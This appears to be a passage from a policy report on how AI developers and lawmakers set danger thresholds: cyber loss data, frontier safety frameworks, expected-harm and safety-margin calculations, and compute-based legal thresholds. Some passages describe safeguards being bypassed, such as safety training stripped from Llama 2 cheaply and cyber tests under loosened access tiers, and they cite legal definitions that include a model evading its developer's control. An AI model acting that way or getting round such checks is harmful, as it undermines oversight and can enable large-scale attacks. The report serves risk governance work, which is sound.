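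So far, a roughly tenfold increase in the discovery of flaws has not led to a surge in confirmed attacks through Microsoft's software. We would expect this if defenders do most of the searching and fix what they find. But attackers can also learn from every fix where the flaw was. During the PHP emergency, a security company published its version of the fix six hours early, which let anyone study the flaw while most servers were still vulnerable.

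### Measured losses since mid-2026

Ransomware gangs list victims on "leak sites" to pressure them into paying, and security companies count the names. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Check Point counted 2,830 in the third quarter of 2026, the most on record. *Ransomware Attacks Surge 23% in October Following Record Quarter* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that NCC Group counted 23% more in October than in September and considers the rise a likely early sign that attackers are turning security flaws into attacks faster.

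These counts are weak evidence about AI. The research firm Comparitech found 2,627 claimed attacks in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, but victims had confirmed only 247 of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026). Comparitech found that claims grew 27% in a single quarter, while Nord Security found growth of 8.6%. Nord Security also explains the rise differently, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026). It says that police takedowns held ransomware down in 2025, the market has since recovered, and two rival gangs are competing for first place. The gangs still get in through stolen passwords and unpatched software.

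More attacks don't necessarily cause more total harm. According to Help Net Security, victims now pay in fewer than one in four ransomware incidents, and the average payment fell 45% in a quarter to just over $1 million. Even if attacks grew by Comparitech's figure of 27%, total payments would have fallen by about 30%, assuming the same share of victims paid. This is a rough calculation that combines two sources, and ransom is only part of the damage. The typical paying victim was also worse off, because the median payment rose 167% over the same quarter.

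Prices in the criminal market allow a crude check on the break-even mechanism. Basic access to a hacked company network cost about $1,427 on average in early 2023 and less than $500 by the third quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (2026). Ransomware gangs claimed about 573 victims a month in 2025 and 718 a month in the first ten months of 2026, an increase of 25%. If this fall in price had taken most gangs past a shared break-even point, we would expect a much larger increase. But access is only one of a gang's costs, so the lower price may not have mattered much.

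British figures show no surge in the worst cyber incidents. The NCSC handled 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026 (ITPro), down from 204 the year before (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents*, 2025). Total reports rose by 6%. It is unclear why nationally significant incidents fell, and the period ended before the PHP emergency. None of the AI use that the NCSC saw in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026).

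Insurance claims measure losses more directly, but the data arrive late. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report by US regulators that was available by October 2026 but covers 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. Claims rose 20% that year, but the number of policies rose 33%, so claims per policy fell by about 10%. The insurer Resilience (2026) has newer data from its own customers. It paid for no losses from AI-specific attacks in the first half of 2026, though it believes AI made phishing and other familiar tricks more effective.

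Insurers would struggle to see AI's contribution even if it were large. Allianz says that confirmed AI losses are low, but that many AI losses are recorded as cyber, product liability or other claims (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). Over time, insurance claims would probably reveal a sudden, several-fold rise in costly attacks on insured companies. They are much less likely to reveal espionage or a gradual increase caused by AI.

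### How reassuring is a quiet period?

In *5 Takes on Mythos*, Philip Fox thinks people draw too much comfort from the absence of harm. He writes that cyber risk from AI built up for years while people ignored it or pointed to the lack of evidence of real-world impact. Their position sounded defensible until Mythos Preview, which he considers an example of a "dangerous threshold effect". He worries that people will make the same mistake about biological weapons, where the damage would be harder to undo.

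The averaging model supports part of Fox's argument. At an index level of 8, only 2% of targets have tipped if the standard deviation is 1, but 42% have if it is 10. Clustered targets therefore look safe until shortly before most of them tip, while widely spread ones should produce visible harm early. Seeing no harm at all would be a worse sign than seeing a moderate, steady rise. The ransomware figures look more like a steady rise, but if Nord Security is right about the cause, we can learn little from them about where AI's tipping points are.

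Fox's argument also has a weakness, because it is compatible with any length of time without harm. It is a good reason not to treat the absence of harm so far as proof of safety, but we can't use it to determine which capability is close to a threshold or predict when harm will occur.

Anthropic was also restricting access to its models' most dangerous abilities during the quiet months of 2026. Epoch AI's warning that owners would have to patch much faster applies if abilities like Mythos Preview's are widely available.

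The PHP emergency gives some idea of how owners would cope without those restrictions. Despite worldwide publicity, patching surged for only two days and then fell sharply, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). After nearly a week, only about a quarter of the PHP services that report their version had the fix. Around two weeks after the patch, about 29 million of 46 million servers were still vulnerable, according to @IT. These figures probably overstate the number of vulnerable servers somewhat, because some suppliers fix the flaw without changing the version number. Even so, most owners fell far short of the NCSC's current advice to patch within hours. The difficulty of adapting the exploit to each server protected many of them, and a model that could adapt it easily would remove much of that protection.

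## Why do safety policies draw lines through a continuum, and how are the lines placed?

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to prepare tests for each new safety level in advance, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic still sets thresholds, as do eight other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The case for thresholds rests on how people make decisions and keep promises, so it holds even if capability increases smoothly.

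### Reasons for a fixed line

A developer can only release a finished model, release it with restrictions, or hold it back. Even if the danger rises smoothly, the best option has to change at some point, and a threshold marks that point. The choice matters most when nobody can undo the harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves its thresholds for risks that meet five tests, one of which is that the harm would be instantaneous or irremediable. For slower, reversible harms, a developer can release a model, watch what happens and adjust.

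Offering more levels of access makes the step between levels smaller. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three levels for approved security professionals, in addition to ordinary access. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. The ordinary safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The model completed 4 of the 50 attempts with the settings for approved defenders and 34 with the settings for authorized attack testing. Anthropic can therefore offer one model at several levels of danger, but it still needs a rule for deciding who gets each level.

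Rules are also easier to check than case-by-case judgments. The legal economist Louis Kaplow compared the two in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes in advance what the law allows, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves a court to decide afterward. Rules take more work to write, because someone has to settle the details beforehand, but less to follow and enforce. Kaplow concluded that the extra work is worthwhile when the same situation comes up often.

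That argument is weaker for frontier models than for drivers, since developers release only a few dozen such models a year and no two are quite alike. Anthropic has moved from rules toward standards. In 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Instead, it required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic says in its current policy that it cannot yet specify in great detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a line.

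This flexibility makes it hard for outsiders to know what result would cross a threshold. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their biology results without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its upper biology threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic never said what higher number would have changed the decision.

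Making a promise in advance can also help a developer resist later pressure. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain capability, the developer must delay release or development until certain safeguards are in place. People who expect the danger next year and people who think it is decades away can both accept this, because it places no burden on the developer until the capability arrives. The developer also makes the decision before it has a finished product to sell and a rival about to launch. Koessler and colleagues similarly think risk thresholds could prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable.

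A company can change or abandon a voluntary safety commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to meeting the industry-wide standard on its own. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. OpenAI had already reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the risk had changed and announcing the adjustment.

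GovAI, a research center on AI governance, says in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that honesty about such constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice. It also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

A shared line would relieve some of this pressure. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show they have contained catastrophic risk, it promises to match their protections and to delay its own work if necessary. To act on that promise, Anthropic has to know what its competitors have done, which is difficult if every company uses its own tests and vague wording.

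Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that outsiders could check. A model crosses their lowest cyber threshold if it completes The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, even once with a budget of 100 million tokens. They considered requiring a success rate such as 5%, but a company can argue that it should be 10% instead. Competitors are more likely to agree on a line between never succeeding and sometimes succeeding.

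### Is the exact point arbitrary?

A model just below any line is almost as dangerous as one just above it, yet the policy treats them differently. Even a finding that a model never succeeds depends on the tester's choices. Models get further on The Last Ones with larger token budgets, so a model that always fails at 100 million tokens might succeed at a billion. Anterola and colleagues therefore fix the token budget as part of the threshold.

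The number of runs also affects whether a model crosses the line. A model crosses when the lower end of a confidence interval for its completion rate is above zero. This requirement is meant to keep one lucky run from deciding the result, but with the type of interval chosen, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. A model with a true completion rate of 5% therefore has a 40% chance of crossing the line in 10 runs and a 92% chance in 50.

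The usual reply is that the exact position of a line can be arbitrary even when the range of sensible positions is not. The risk of a crash rises continuously with the alcohol in a driver's blood. England sets the legal limit at 0.08% and most of Europe sets it at 0.05%, and nobody can prove that either number is exactly right. But a limit of 0.4% would be indefensible, because that much alcohol can kill the driver. A limit somewhere in the sensible range is much better than none, because without one every driver would judge their own fitness to drive.

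Regulators can also avoid a sudden change in treatment by drawing two lines. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million, as Koessler and colleagues report. Between the two, operators have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, but someone has to judge what is practicable for each plant in that range.

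The case for an arbitrary threshold depends on people roughly agreeing about the range it should fall in. Safety researchers have decades of crash data to guide alcohol limits for drivers, but nothing comparable for AI. An arbitrary threshold is also easy to move, since nobody can show that the new one is wrong. A company that wants to release a model slightly above its threshold can always find reasons why the threshold should have been higher.

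### Starting from tolerable risk

Developers can narrow the range by deciding how much harm is acceptable before they decide how much capability is. Koessler and colleagues recommend this order:

1. Set a risk threshold. For example, the chance that criminals use the system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.
2. Build a risk model that traces the paths from the system's abilities to that damage.
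3. Use the model to find the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back under.
4. Make that capability the trigger for those safeguards, and rely mainly on it for decisions about particular systems.

Most industries that use risk thresholds compare them directly with an estimate of the risk. US nuclear regulators instead use them to work out which safety measures are adequate. Koessler and colleagues prefer a similarly indirect approach for AI, using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, because evaluators can measure capabilities more reliably than risks. A poor risk estimate still affects where the capability threshold is set, but the developer does not have to produce a new estimate under pressure before every release.

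The first step still requires value judgments. Koessler and colleagues list three: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how to handle uncertainty in both. They think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to decide. They also warn that a risk threshold gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates. That incentive is a serious problem if the developer that wants to release an AI model also models its risks, and it is one reason they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

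### An expected-harm calculation for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues show what such a calculation could look like. They apply the expected-harm formula (attempts × chance of success × harm per success) to ten types of attack, from mass phishing to national-scale sabotage, and add up the extra harm that AI causes in a year. Then they multiply it by a factor s that depends on how the developer releases the model:

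harm under a release condition = s × harm under public access

The value of s is 1 for public access, where anyone can use the model through the developer's servers. It can exceed 1 for open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards, retrain it and build it into attack software.

One of the ten types is ransomware against large companies. Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of which succeed and cost the victim $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They then assume that public access to a model like Mythos Preview adds 10% more attempts. The extra attempts succeed 60% of the time, which is how often the newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones. The extra harm is

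5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

We can derive a capability threshold from the same figures by working backward from a tolerable level of harm. Suppose society will tolerate $1 billion a year in extra harm from this type of attack. If all 5,000 attempts under public access succeeded, they would cost $20 billion, so the success rate can be at most 5%. The table gives the maximum rate for other release conditions, and its last column gives the estimates by Anterola and colleagues for all ten types of attack at Mythos Preview's level.

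| Release condition | s for ransomware against large companies | Highest tolerable success rate | Extra harm per year, all ten types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 2.5% | $136 billion |
| Public access | 1 | 5% | $68 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.55 | 9% | $39 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.009 | no limit | $0.3 billion |

If only vetted users had access, even a model that always succeeded at this type of attack would add only $180 million a year in damage. One capability threshold therefore can't suit every release condition. Anterola and colleagues compare the annual totals with $1 billion, the figure in California's definition of a catastrophic incident. They conclude that public access to a model like Mythos Preview is too risky, but that restricted access could be acceptable if it cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. California's figure applies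 to a single incident, so comparing it with an annual total gives only a sense of scale.

The values of s are the weakest part of the calculation. Anterola and colleagues chose them without citing evidence and treat them as targets for auditors to check. For vetted access, their values run from 0.001 for unskilled attackers to 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers. Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5 are relevant, but they measure only how often safeguards stop the model. An auditor would also need to know how often attackers pass the vetting, steal an approved account or disguise their requests.

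The 60% success rate is also doubtful, because The Last Ones has no active defenders. Anterola and colleagues multiply separate estimates for each phase of a similar attack and get 8.4%, which would reduce the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. On the other hand, the calculation could underestimate the harm, because it counts only the new attempts, and existing attackers could use the model too. If their success rate also rose from 50% to 60%, the extra harm would be $32 billion.

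A larger problem is that 73% of the $68 billion comes from phishing, fraud and other simple attacks, and The Last Ones is a poor measure of a model's ability to help with those. By the same method, a model that never completed the range would still add about $50 billion a year under public access. If $1 billion is the limit, the threshold should come well before the first completion. Anterola and colleagues say that their proposed threshold does not depend on the dollar figures, which do not support placing it there. The figures are more useful for identifying what to measure next, especially how well access controls work and how much AI helps with ordinary fraud. The estimate also leaves out everything AI does for defenders.

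### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and concluded that the evidence is too thin for a numerical threshold. For cyberattacks, experts can use records of breaches and losses to correct a bad estimate. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that experts can estimate the three terms but have no usable record to test those estimates against. There have been almost no attempts, nobody has observed a success rate for the whole process, and the number of casualties is hypothetical.

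A good indicator would cover the whole process from planning to release, leave room for better models to score higher, and have the confidence of several organizations. Anterola and colleagues found no existing test that met all three conditions. Leading models score about 52% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with about 22% for experts, but knowledge is only part of what an attacker needs. Obtaining materials, stabilizing an agent, and spreading it require physical work or hands-on skill. If those stages remain very difficult, large improvements in planning hardly change the chance of success.

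Those barriers may not last. Anterola and colleagues point to AI design tools, automated laboratories, and a report that current models can guide users through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They describe what a future threshold might look like instead of setting one now. It would be met if AI at least doubled the estimated chance of a successful attack, even allowing for uncertainty, and the improvement came mainly in the physical stages. Experts have not yet produced the stage-by-stage estimates this requires.

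### How early should the line trigger?

Even a developer that knows roughly which level of capability is dangerous should add safeguards before a model appears to reach that level, because tests are imprecise and adding safeguards too late is worse than adding them too early. The safety margin is the distance between the level that triggers safeguards and the dangerous level.

Assume that missing a dangerous model costs 100 times as much as adding needless safeguards to a harmless one, and that the safeguards work. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous. Without safeguards, the expected cost is 100p. With safeguards it is 1 − p, because they are wasted only if the model is harmless. Safeguards are therefore the better choice when

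100p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/101, or about 1%

Now suppose that a test's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that models become dangerous at level D. If a model scores M and the developer knows nothing else about it, the chance that its true capability exceeds D is 1 − Φ((D − M)/σ), where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. Setting this equal to 1% gives

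M = D − 2.33σ

The developer should act when the score is still about 2.3 standard deviations below the danger level.

| Cost of missing a dangerous model, relative to needless safeguards | Act when the chance of danger exceeds | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9% | 1.3σ |
| 100 times | 1% | 2.3σ |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 3.1σ |
| 10,000 times | 0.01% | 3.7σ |

People who disagree tenfold about the stakes would place the trigger within about one standard deviation of each other. Small errors in its position also add little expected loss, which is the best argument that the line doesn't have to be exactly right. If the chance of danger is 1.2%, a developer that does nothing has an expected loss of 1.2 units, compared with 0.99 if it acts. If the chance is 30%, the expected loss is 30 units if it does nothing and 0.7 if it acts.

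Halving the measurement error halves the margin, so better tests benefit developers as well as the public. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. If it is a 95% interval, the standard deviation is a little less than one doubling, and the margin is about 2.2 doublings. A developer that considered a 40-hour time horizon dangerous would have to act when the measured horizon reached just under 9 hours, which is about nine months early at the recent pace of progress.

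The real margin should probably be wider, because nobody knows the danger level D exactly. If the uncertainty about D is as large as the measurement error, the combined standard deviation is 1.4 times that of the measurement error alone, and the developer should act a little over a year early. A developer that tests only every six months should add another one and a half doublings to allow for progress between tests. The margin would need to be wider still if very large errors are more common than a bell curve predicts, which they may be.

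Tests can also be consistently wrong in one direction. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason in writing or choosing the best of several answers, though it thought a large underestimate was unlikely. Repeating a test that always scores models too low does not help, so the developer has to lower the trigger by the full size of the error.

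The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in the scale of training, which would have more than covered the fourfold growth that the 2024 version allowed between comprehensive assessments. The company then found that it could not confidently predict what a model would be able to do after such an increase, and it replaced the buffer with informal estimates. It saw little immediate risk in this change because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said that numerical predictions might become necessary later. The informal approach therefore relies on capabilities continuing to improve smoothly, and it would be least reliable for abilities that appear abruptly.

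A wide margin also burdens legitimate users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the company chose a "wider safety margin" for Fable's cyber safeguards because the model was more capable. Anthropic accepted that the safeguards would block some harmless work so that they would miss fewer attacks. This margin applies to individual requests rather than whole models, but the reasoning is the same.

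### How three companies word their thresholds

OpenAI's wording describes what a model can do. Its April 2025 framework has two cyber levels, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce:

- **High:** the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It can do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.
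- **Critical:** the model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human help. Alternatively, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

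Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework defines its single cyber level by harm in the world. A model reaches that level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level but not Google DeepMind's if few attackers would use the ability or defenders could cope with it. As society's defenses improved, a model would also need to be more capable to reach Google DeepMind's level. Defining the level by harm is closer to what people care about, but it requires the company to estimate that harm as well as test the model.

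Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold. The May 2025 version mentioned sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but said the right threshold and safeguards were unclear. Anterola and colleagues note that the February 2026 rewrite dropped the category without settling the question. The July 2026 version still has only four thresholds, one each for known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

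Anthropic does address cyber risk. It tests its models' cyber abilities and restricts access to them. It also has a separate framework for complying with California law, which Anthropic says covers cyberattacks and sorts models into tiers of capability. But its main policy does not commit it in advance to a particular response when a model reaches a particular level of cyber capability.

The three companies agree more closely on the lower biology threshold, which for all three concerns help for people with limited expertise or resources. The exact wording still matters. Anthropic's upper threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" experts create new weapons. In April 2026 the company acknowledged that many models already met this description, read literally. Since May it has asked whether a model could replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would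 otherwise have to recruit. This is easier to picture than "significant help" but still hard to test.

For automated AI research, the thresholds look more precise than they are. Anthropic's is crossed when AI doubles the rate of progress, so that two years' worth happens in one. OpenAI's Critical level is reached when AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. Anterola and colleagues show that the two can add the same amount of progress, since doubling the pace for a year and going five times as fast for three months both gain 12 extra months. They propose the fivefold pace as a common minimum because all three companies' wording is compatible with it. The two thresholds are still not equivalent, because a developer that doubled its pace and kept it there for a decade could cross Anthropic's in the first year and never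 reach OpenAI's.

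## Can training compute or company revenue stand in for danger?

Developers can test a model against a capability threshold only once the model exists. Lawmakers have mostly set thresholds for training compute and company revenue instead, which are easier to measure. Neither measures danger, so these thresholds work only if dangerous models tend to need a lot of compute or come from large companies.

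### What the laws count

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold (European Commission, *Article 51*), using criteria that include the model's size, training data, and types of input and output (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

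The US government used a higher figure. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results for any model above 10^26 FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order (Federal Register, 2023) set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Its drafters evidently thought that the danger of a given amount of computing varied by field. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (The White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

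California's SB 53 kept the 10^26 figure and added a test of company size. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), anyone who trains a model above that figure is a "frontier developer" and must publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish a safety framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but they choose the thresholds themselves.

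New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) and Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026) now use the same two tests. Illinois also requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year.

| Law | Training compute | Company test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | over 10^25 FLOP | none | in force |
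| US Executive Order 14110 | over 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological models | none | revoked |
| California SB 53 | over 10^26 FLOP | revenue over $500 million for the main duties | in force |
| New York RAISE Act | over 10^26 FLOP | same as California | takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | over 10^26 FLOP | same as California | disclosure from January 2027, frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

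### What counts as a catastrophe

The three state laws share a definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
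- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

The definition leaves out a lot of serious harm. Suppose criminals use a model in 300 ransomware attacks that each cost the victim $4 million. The total is $1.2 billion, but no single attack comes close to the limit. The requirement of "no meaningful human oversight" excludes even more, such as a $2 billion cyberattack in which a gang closely directed the model. The definition would still cover a terrorist who received expert-level help with a biological weapon.

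The definition determines which risks a company has to assess, but not which companies the law covers. A developer whose largest model took 9×10^25 FLOP to train has no duties under any of the three laws, however dangerous that model is.

### Compute as a first filter

The best-known defense of compute thresholds is Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that regulators need a way to pick out models for closer examination before anyone has tested them, and that compute is the best measure available for this.

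A developer can work out a model's training compute in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. One Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9×10^20 operations a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in 12 weeks would take about 4,400 of these chips, and reaching 10^26 would take about 44,000. Real training runs need more, because chips rarely work at full speed. A company that rents out this many chips can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code.

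Compute also tracks general ability reasonably well, and people use more capable models more widely and rely on them more. A developer could stay below the threshold by using less compute, but would usually end up with a weaker model. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small companies.

The count of training compute does not have to be exact. Heim and Koessler report that this compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, a developer who miscounts by a factor of two is off by only six months of growth.

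Heim and Koessler would use capability tests to choose safeguards, so if a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a worse mistake, because the later tests may never take place.

### How the same ability falls below the line

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker's conclusion that such thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The central problem is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years

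compute needed = original compute / g^t

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that g has been about 3 in recent years. Chan and colleagues estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months, which implies a g of about 6.3. The table shows the results of applying both values to an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Years from now | Threefold gain per year | 6.3-fold gain per year |
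|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3×10^25 | 1.6×10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1×10^25 | 2.5×10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7×10^24 | 3.9×10^23 |

With a threefold yearly gain, a developer could reach the same ability after two years with a ninth of the compute that triggers the American state laws. After about 25 months, the required compute would fall below the EU's threshold. At the faster pace, that would take 15 months.

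Heim and Koessler accept that efficiency gains weaken the link between compute and risk, but they expect this to happen gradually. They also say a threshold could be raised if models above it turn out to be fairly harmless, or if society gets better at coping with them.

Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest training run of 2023, used about 5×10^25 FLOP. With threefold efficiency gains each year, an equally capable model would need only about 1.9×10^24 FLOP three years later, less than a fifth of the EU's threshold. If the Commission lowered the threshold to keep such models covered, it would be supervising a level of ability that the public has had for years without catastrophe. But leaving the threshold alone gradually raises the level of ability at which the law applies. That is reasonable if the level was too low at first, though it would then rise as fast as research advances, and society's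 defenses may not improve as quickly.

### Ability that the count misses

Training after the initial run has become a bigger problem for compute thresholds since 2024. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving it out of the count, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1% of the initial run's compute. But they also cited estimates that improvements made after the initial run could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Much of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from these later stages.

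Lawmakers did not follow the recommendation. All three state laws count the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. A recital to the EU's Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Including these stages makes the total more accurate, but it can still understate a model's capability. Suppose a developer spends 5×10^25 FLOP on the initial run and 1% more on later training that improves the model as much as a fivefold increase in initial compute would. The official total is 5.05×10^25, about half the American threshold, but the model performs like one trained with 2.5×10^26, well above the threshold.

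Training compute totals leave out the computing done when a model is used. A model can reason for longer before it answers, look up information, or produce many answers and pick the best. In 2025 Toby Ord argued that governance by training compute thresholds could stop working if developers shifted their growing computing budgets from training to use. In AISI's simulated cyberattacks, models got further with larger token budgets, which supports part of this argument. A regulator who knows only how a model was trained can't tell how much its users will spend on running it.

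Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, can also keep a capable model below the training-compute threshold. This particularly challenges Heim and Koessler's expectation of gradual change. Ordinary efficiency gains take years to bring an ability to models far below the threshold, but a distilled model can appear soon after the large model. None of the definitions explicitly adds the large model's training compute to the small one's total.

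*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) suggests a sensible way to use such an imperfect measure. High compute could place a model in a stricter category, but low compute could not keep it out of one if capability tests suggested it belonged there. The EU comes closest to this approach because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. However, the Commission still has to learn that the model exists and is dangerous, and a developer below the threshold has less reason to provide that evidence.

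### More models above the line

Growing budgets are putting many models over the threshold, even though efficiency gains let some capable ones stay below it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected the world's total AI compute and divided it among models of different sizes based on the pattern of earlier years. About 30 public models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, they forecast a rise from 2 models to 81, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148.

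The number of models that regulators have to supervise could be quite different. Some of these models will never be sold in Europe, and some may generate only images or video. But companies that modify an existing model could take on duties of their own, and the forecast doesn't include them. Even so, an office that planned for 30 models could have to supervise several times as many, most of them no longer among the most capable.

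Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That is a manageable number, but the threshold works only if the leading models are the only dangerous ones. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help someone build a weapon, an equally capable new model is just as dangerous after a competitor trains one with 10^28. Developers would also struggle to know in advance whether the rule covered them, because that depends on the size of their competitors' training runs.

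### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should instead single out companies, for example by how much they spend on AI research and development, and regulate how they operate. Such a test would work equally well whether a company used its computing power for initial training, reinforcement learning or running its models. The approach also suits risks that don't come from any one released model, such as poor security or internal use of unreleased systems.

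This approach fails when a dangerous model costs little to produce. A small company could distill a capable model, or a criminal could modify one that a large company has released. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter open model, with less than $200 of computing. No spending or revenue test would cover someone who did that. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require more legislation.

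The state laws adopt only part of the idea. They use revenue to narrow the group of companies already selected by compute, so a company with a dangerous model avoids the main duties if it falls below either limit. Applying those duties to companies above either limit would miss fewer dangerous models, but it would also cover many companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

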